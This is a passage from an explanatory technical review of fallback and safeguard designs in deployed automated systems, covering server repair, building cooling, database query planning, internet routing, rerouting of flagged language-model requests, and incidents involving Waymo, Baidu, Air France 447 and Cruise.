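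For each case, Deoxys estimates $\tau$, the expected downtime after redeploying minus the expected downtime after rebooting, along with a lower and an upper bound. It reboots if $\tau$ is positive and redeploys if it is negative. The system falls back to Microsoft's older policy when

$$|\tau|<1\quad\text{and}\quad \tau_{\text{upper}}-\tau_{\text{lower}}>15,$$

in a time unit that Microsoft keeps confidential. The older policy waits for a period that depends mainly on the type of hardware, reboots the server, and then waits again before deciding whether to redeploy.

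The gate rejects a case only if both conditions hold, so it rejects few cases, about 2.3%. An estimate of 0.5 with bounds of 0 and 1 passes because the two actions would lead to nearly the same downtime. An estimate of 5 with bounds of −5 and 15 also passes, even though the bounds don't establish which action is better.

In a separate test, the fallback reduced interruptions (forced resets of virtual machines) by 18.1%, while downtime stayed similar. Similar downtime is unsurprising, since the gate acts only where the predicted difference is small. The drop in interruptions is surprisingly large, because if the rejected cases caused an average number of interruptions, preventing all of those would reduce the total by only 2.3%. A wrong repair can lead to further failures on the same server, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain part of it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues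 do not report the size of this test, but in their main test, 2.3% of the cases under Deoxys would have been only about 18.

The main test ran from February to June 2023 in 23 regions. The researchers randomly assigned servers to Deoxys or the older policy, and each server kept the same policy throughout. One small group of servers always rebooted, and another always redeployed. The table converts the reported differences to a scale where the older policy scores 100.

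| Policy | Failures handled | Average downtime | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 845 | 100 | 100 |
| Always reboot | 98 | 127 | 111 |
| Always redeploy | 106 | 62 | 58 |
| Deoxys | 802 | 47 | 51 |

Deoxys reduced average downtime by 53%, but always redeploying, which requires no learning, achieved nearly three quarters of that reduction. That estimate comes from only 106 failures, but it suggests that the older policy was a weak baseline. Microsoft does not always redeploy because doing so takes too much spare capacity.

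The older policy is also the one Deoxys falls back to. Using it can still make sense for the few cases the gate rejects, because it waits, and some servers recover on their own. The researchers acknowledge that some alarms come from network problems rather than broken servers, and they suggest training a model to decide when to wait.

Deoxys has no cap on switching, and one of its safeguards forces a change after repeated failures. If a server has failed more than ten times in ten days, the system redeploys its virtual machines whatever the model recommends, takes the server out of use and refers it to an engineer for investigation. This rule applied to about 8% of cases and overruled a recommended reboot in 13% of those, or about 1% of all cases. A later review found that more than 96% of the servers in the overruled cases were prone to errors that a reboot would not have fixed. Because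 the rule does not depend on the model's confidence, it can catch high-confidence errors, which the confidence gate cannot.

### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that DeepMind and Google put in charge of cooling at several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system calculates its confidence in each possible setting, discards those with low confidence and chooses among the rest. If it discards the setting with the best prediction, it can still use the next best, whereas a system that checks only a single proposal would revert to the default.

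The local control system then checks the chosen setting against its own safety limits. If the learned system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the site's existing rules at any time. The handover is gradual to prevent sudden changes in the equipment.

Gamble and Gao report that a machine-learned control system in data centres achieved energy savings of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. They compared the system with the data centres' past performance, so other changes at the sites may have contributed to the savings. They also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability. They do not report how much this restriction reduced the savings or how often control returned to the existing rules.

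Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give much more detail about a later system for commercial buildings. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a maker of building controls, on the chillers that produce cold water for air conditioning. Ten neural networks predict energy use and 24 quantities that have to stay within limits, such as water temperature. If the networks' average prediction for a quantity is $\mu$, the spread of their predictions is $\sigma$ and the upper limit is $u$, the system keeps a setting only if

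$$\mu+\sigma\le u.$$

Suppose the limit is 45°F. A setting with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F and a spread of 0.3°F passes. A setting with a predicted temperature of 44.2°F and a spread of 1.0°F fails, even though its predicted temperature is lower. Greater disagreement among the networks requires a larger safety margin.

The system normally chooses the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it applies a bonus for disagreement instead, so that it sometimes tries promising settings it has little data on. It would never collect that data if it always rejected uncertain proposals.

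The building's existing rule-based controller was the default, and it took over if the learned system broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if no permitted setting remained. Staff could also switch the learned system off manually, and someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume. A manual restart prevents rapid switching between controllers, but the savings stop until someone restarts the learned system.

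Some fallbacks resulted from badly chosen limits. The facility managers had never had to write down all the limits precisely, and some combinations left the learned system with no permitted setting. In other cases, the existing controller used settings that the learned system was not allowed to use. It also broke some of the limits itself. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct conflicting limits and relax those that were too tight.

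One limit protected the equipment by preventing the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. A decision to turn one off therefore had to remain right for 24 five-minute steps, while most other settings required predictions only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. This was too hard for their learned model, so the researchers eventually used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers.

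Luo and colleagues alternated each building daily between the learned system and the existing controller for three months. Comparing hours with similar weather and demand, they found energy savings of about 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance. However, they excluded the first two hours after every handover, so the figures leave out any energy lost in changing controllers. They could not measure the effect of each safeguard separately because the tests were too short and conditions varied too much.

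*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats these results as two live experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a primary source, though Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. Both systems discard risky settings before choosing one.

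### Planning database queries

A database can usually answer a query in several ways, for example by combining tables in a different order. Its query planner chooses the plan it estimates will run fastest, but the estimates are often wrong. *Kepler* (Doshi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) trained neural networks to find faster plans for queries that applications send repeatedly with different values. It ran candidate plans on sample queries and recorded how long each took.

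Kepler uses the network's plan if the network's confidence is at least 0.9, and otherwise uses the database's standard planner. The researchers chose a type of network designed to detect inputs unlike its training data, so its confidence score can reflect unfamiliar inputs as well as ambiguous ones.

Both tests used one kind of query to a database of question-and-answer websites. One test left some websites out of the training data, and the other left out the most recent dates. The table gives total running time, with the standard planner's time set to 100. A query counts as a slowdown if it took at least 10% longer than it did under the standard planner.

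| Measure | Unfamiliar websites | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, best available plans | 96 | 49 |
| Total time, Kepler without fallback | 128 | 54 |
| Total time, Kepler with fallback | 100 | 55 |
| Slowdowns without fallback | 23.8% | 3.3% |
| Slowdowns with fallback | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With unfamiliar websites, the fallback prevented a 28% increase in total time. Even perfect choices would have saved only 4%, so there was little to lose by falling back. Doshi and colleagues write that some of the speed-up remained in both tests, but in this one the total time was 0.3% longer than with the standard planner.

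With later dates, the fallback nearly eliminated slowdowns but increased total time by about 2%. It is worthwhile if an unexpectedly slow query does more harm than a slightly longer average query time, as it might in a service that promises a response within a fixed time.

Across the whole benchmark, queries ran on average 2.41 times as fast with Kepler as with the standard planner. Collecting the training data took an average of 39 days of processor time for each kind of query. If a query takes one second and a better plan halves that, the database has to run it about 6.7 million times to recover the time spent on collection. Doshi and colleagues expect leaner data collection to reduce that time. They tested Kepler inside the PostgreSQL database, so the results come from a working research system, not from commercial service.

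Microsoft put a more restricted design, QO-Advisor, into regular use. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it adjusts the query planner of SCOPE, the company's system for processing very large datasets. The planner has 256 rules, most of which can be turned on or off. Once a day, a learned model proposes at most one rule change for each recurring job.

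QO-Advisor then drops any proposal that raises the planner's cost estimate. It test-runs a small number of the remaining jobs with and without the proposed change, and a second model uses the results to predict whether the change would slow the job in regular use. If the change passes these checks, it takes effect the next time the job runs. Otherwise, the job keeps the default rules.

This gate runs before the job starts, so it can use evidence from test runs that a gate at query time would not have. The tests are expensive, however, and engineers need a larger budget for them if they want stronger protection against slowdowns. An earlier version tried 1,000 random combinations of rules for each job and test-ran ten of them, which was too expensive to maintain.

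QO-Advisor allows only one rule change per job, which limits the size of each change but not the number of changes over time. If a job slows down, engineers know which rule to restore, but the system misses any improvement that depends on changing two rules together. It also covers only recurring jobs, which make up more than 60% of all jobs. Microsoft had enabled QO-Advisor by default when Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues published their account in 2022.

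### Route flap damping on the internet

Internet routers have long used a switching limit, although it relies on fixed rules rather than learned models. Networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a link repeatedly fails and recovers, the resulting updates can spread widely and burden distant routers. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes a method to reduce this load and prevent sustained oscillation without delaying routes that are generally stable.

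The router keeps a penalty for each route. Every change to the route, called a flap, adds a fixed amount, and the penalty then decays. If it starts at $P_0$ and halves every $h$ minutes, after $t$ minutes it is

$$P(t)=P_0\,2^{-t/h}.$$

When the penalty exceeds the *suppress threshold*, the router stops using the route. It starts again when the penalty falls below a lower *reuse threshold*. The gap between the two thresholds is a form of hysteresis.

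Suppose each flap adds 1,000 to a route's penalty, the penalty halves every 15 minutes, the suppress threshold is 2,000 and the reuse threshold is 750. A route flaps three times at two-minute intervals. Its penalty is 1,000 after the first flap, 1,912 after the second and 2,743 after the third, so the router suppresses it. Even if the route stays stable from then on, the penalty takes another 28 minutes to fall to 750.

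If the flaps continue at regular intervals of $T$ minutes, the penalty just after each flap approaches

$$\frac{1000}{1-2^{-T/15}}.$$

This equals 2,000 at one flap every 15 minutes, so the router suppresses a regularly flapping route only if it flaps more often. These settings look lenient towards a route that fails once.

One failure can produce many flaps. When a route disappears, routers may try a series of other paths before they settle, and a distant router can count each attempt as a flap. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping can greatly lengthen the time that relatively stable routes take to settle. In the example, a brief failure that reaches a distant router as three changes would make a healthy route unavailable there for 28 minutes.

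Operators saw signs of the same effect in their own networks. In *Route Flap Damping* (2002), a message to a network operators' mailing list, an engineer at the Austrian academic network ACOnet compared two connections to much of the American internet. The routers on the two connections recorded many of the same unstable destinations, but the one on the longer path counted two to three times as many flaps. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for some routers than for others, even when the failure is the same.

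Pei, Massey and Zhang later found in simulations that damping worked as intended only when routes flapped persistently. After just a few flaps, the network took longer to settle than the designers had expected. Damping was therefore least reliable for the routes Villamizar had wanted to protect.

Slides from a 2002 meeting of RIPE, a forum for European network operators, called the settings too aggressive and suggested a higher suppress threshold. They also recommended more leniency where no alternative route exists. Suppressing a route may do little harm if the router has another good one, but otherwise it makes the destination unreachable.

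In 2006, RIPE's routing working group advised operators not to use damping in the form routers then implemented. Its revised advice in 2013 accepted damping again, with a suppress threshold of at least 6,000. At that threshold, the burst of three flaps in the example no longer causes suppression. A route that keeps flapping every two minutes is still suppressed, but at the ninth flap, 16 minutes after the first, instead of at the third, after four minutes. The higher threshold protects healthy routes but lets through more changes from unstable ones.

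A switching cap on a learned system can fail similarly if it counts changes that the gate caused, as in the earlier chattering example.

### Passing flagged requests to a less capable model

Some language-model services screen users' requests with a separate classifier, which estimates how likely a request is to seek dangerous help, for example with a cyberattack. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a less capable model answers instead of the usual one. The weaker model is less able to give dangerous help, and a person whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer.

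When misuse is rare, most flagged requests can be harmless even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the classifier flags 95% of these and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 950 dangerous requests and 4,995 harmless ones. If the service reroutes every flagged request, it reroutes only 0.6% of its traffic, but 84% of the rerouted requests are false alarms.

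The loss from a false alarm depends on how much less capable the weaker model is. If the usual model would complete 80% of the harmless flagged requests and the weaker one completes 65%, the service loses about 750 completed tasks per million requests. False alarms mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as engineers who test their own systems for security flaws. An engineer who makes 40 requests a day and has 10% of them flagged gets the weaker model four times a day, while most users may never encounter it.

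The designers also have to decide how long the fallback lasts. If it applies to a single message, the usual model can return for the next one, but answer quality may change repeatedly within a conversation. If it applies to the rest of the conversation, the answers are more consistent, but one false alarm affects every later request.

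## Incidents in which the fallback caused the trouble

A fallback that handles single failures well can do harm if many units need it at once, or if it starts in a situation its designers did not foresee. The best-documented recent cases involve driverless taxis, because they fail in public and regulators demand explanations. The companies have described their fallback rules but have seldom reported the software's confidence when a rule took effect.

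### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. The company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

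Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for the first few hours the cars crossed the affected intersections without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual number. Answers came late, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

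Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, over three quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without one, but a single car stopped in the wrong place can block a fire truck.

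The power cut also made it harder to get help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests. The county transport agency SFCTA says the same backlog slowed answers on the company's hotline for emergency services. An official told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that city staff called the hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so they may have needed to be freed in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

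### Why a common cause overwhelms a human fallback

Suppose 1,000 cars each send a help request an average of once every ten hours, so the fleet needs about 100 answers an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about 10, and a team that can give 300 answers an hour almost never falls behind. If a power cut then makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving, the fleet needs 6,000 answers an hour to keep moving.

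A waiting car makes no further requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then nearly the whole fleet is standing still. In the first ten minutes, all 1,000 cars ask for help and the team answers 50. After that, about 50 cars are driving at any time and 950 are waiting. With $N$ cars, $C$ answers an hour and $D$ hours of driving between requests, the number waiting is about $N-CD$, or close to zero if $CD$ is larger than $N$.

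| Each car asks | Answers needed per hour | Answers available per hour | Cars waiting | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten hours | 100 | 300 | Very few | Short |
| Every ten minutes | 6,000 | 300 | 950 | 190 minutes |
| Every ten minutes | 6,000 | 600 | 900 | 90 minutes |
| Once in four hours | 250 | 300 | Few | Short |

Doubling the team gets only 50 more cars moving, whereas cutting requests to one every four hours clears the queue with the original team. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that, after the outage, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In this example, backup staff would not help much unless they outnumbered the regular team many times over.

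Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or how long staff took to answer them, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each answer takes a minute, they can answer 4,200 requests an hour from the entire fleet. The 829 cars in the blackout area would have needed nearly 5,000 answers an hour if each had sent a request every ten minutes.

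### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes to address the common cause. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region then have more information about the signals and make fewer requests, so one decision by staff replaces many separate answers. However, cars also cross more dark intersections without asking for confirmation, and if staff mark the wrong region, the mistake affects every car there.

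Even with an earlier alert, Waymo would still have had to decide when to stop the service. The company told the San Francisco hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely. It also said that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

Waymo's cars blocked traffic again in 2026, for different reasons. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that in July, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and obstructed streets for hours. Like the hovering drone described earlier, they could wait only as long as their batteries lasted.

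*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused jams in November because they could not get through flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its service in the city. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Taking cars off the road early limits how many can get stuck, but it requires advance warning, which is possible for a storm but not for a substation fire.

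### When the connection is both the trigger and the remedy

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so roughly a tenth of it stopped.

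ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stops to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. It adds that several vehicles ran into the back of stopped taxis. Baidu has not confirmed this explanation. Five months after the incident, it had still not published the cause or the fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). An industry insider quoted there suspected that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check.

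If the commentary is right, the rule had a worse flaw than Waymo's, because a car that stops when it loses its connection cannot use that connection to get help. One passenger read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then reached customer service through an emergency button and left the car. Others reportedly waited nearly two hours, some of them reluctant to step out into heavy traffic.

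China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the incident (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard now requires cars to control themselves safely using their own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly on suburban roads. A sudden stop is less disruptive on simpler roads, but the return to service there does not show whether Baidu changed the rule.

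### Air France 447

Aircraft whose control rules are fixed rather than learned can fail in the same way. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, described the sequence of events in its 2012 final report.

The aircraft had three airspeed probes so that its computers could disregard a faulty one. This works if the probes fail independently, but ice crystals probably blocked them at the same time. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall (a loss of lift from the wings).

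The faulty readings lasted less than a minute. In that time the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The fallback depended on the crew flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which the airline had not trained them to do.

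A second safeguard made recovery harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid, which left the pilots without a warning in some of the most dangerous moments. When they lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

Regulators required airlines to replace the probe model, and the BEA recommended training in manual flight at high altitude. An insulin pump also returns control to a person when its sensor data are inadequate, but its wearer usually has far more time to respond than a pilot does.

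### A car that moved when it should have stayed put

In the Cruise collision of October 2023, the fallback moved the car, which was the opposite of the problem in the Waymo outage. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator. The table gives times relative to the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

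| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software detects an obstacle ahead and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
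| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to its final stop, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The software had two fallbacks for such collisions. For a serious frontal collision, it would make an emergency stop and stay there. For a less serious one, it would pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic. It located an impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore selected the pull-over fallback.

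The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even under the wrong rule. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

To choose the right fallback, the software needed the pedestrian's location, but its tracking of her had been intermittent for more than a second before the impact. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected the choice, because the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person in a collision. A rule requiring an emergency stop whenever tracking was unreliable would probably have kept the car still.

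The failed assumption was that the system could safely reach its default from its current state. Pulling over can be safe after a minor side collision, but not with a person under the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the industry calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition", although the term only means a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal, and the definition does not cover the danger of reaching that stop.

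Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, a little over three seconds after the car first stopped, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. A short wait could have given them time to see her and keep the car still. He suspects that Cruise favoured quick movement partly because critics had complained about its stranded cars blocking traffic. Waymo's cars drew the same complaint two years later for waiting too long, so a single rule for every stop is unlikely to work. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until someone has checked around and underneath it, but at a dark signal it should avoid stopping in the intersection.

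A different safeguard finally stopped the car and limited the harm. This monitor compared wheel speeds and did not use the mistaken object tracking. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet (30 m). This is a practical reason to base a second fallback on different sensors from the first.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November and eventually ended its robotaxi service.

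### The harm that nobody records

The public record of these incidents depends heavily on the companies involved. Cruise's first two mandatory reports to the federal road-safety regulator did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, so anyone relying on them would have counted a collision but missed the fallback's part in the injury. Koopman warns that Exponent's analysis and the accompanying legal report, both commissioned by Cruise, leave out safety recommendations and probably present the company as favourably as possible.

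Waymo at first claimed that its count of stops was confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later. It knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city's emergency director said her colleagues had moved many. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes the company's representative admitting a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo and the director may have been counting different things, so their statements do not establish how much delay the cars caused.

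The largest gap in incident records is how often the same fallback prevented harm. Suppose two rules for stopping a car each cause two crashes a year, but the first prevents 20 and the second prevents one. Their incident records would be the same, although the first rule reduces crashes by 18 a year and the second adds one. Before the Air France crash, other crews had lost their speed readings to ice and kept control of their aircraft, but those flights drew far less attention.

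Waymo could start to fill this gap with records it probably already has. Each time a car requests confirmation, a remote worker either lets it proceed or tells it to wait. The share of requests where the worker says to wait would show how often the check changes what the car does. Engineers could then simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead in those cases, and compare the avoided collisions with the delays the check caused.
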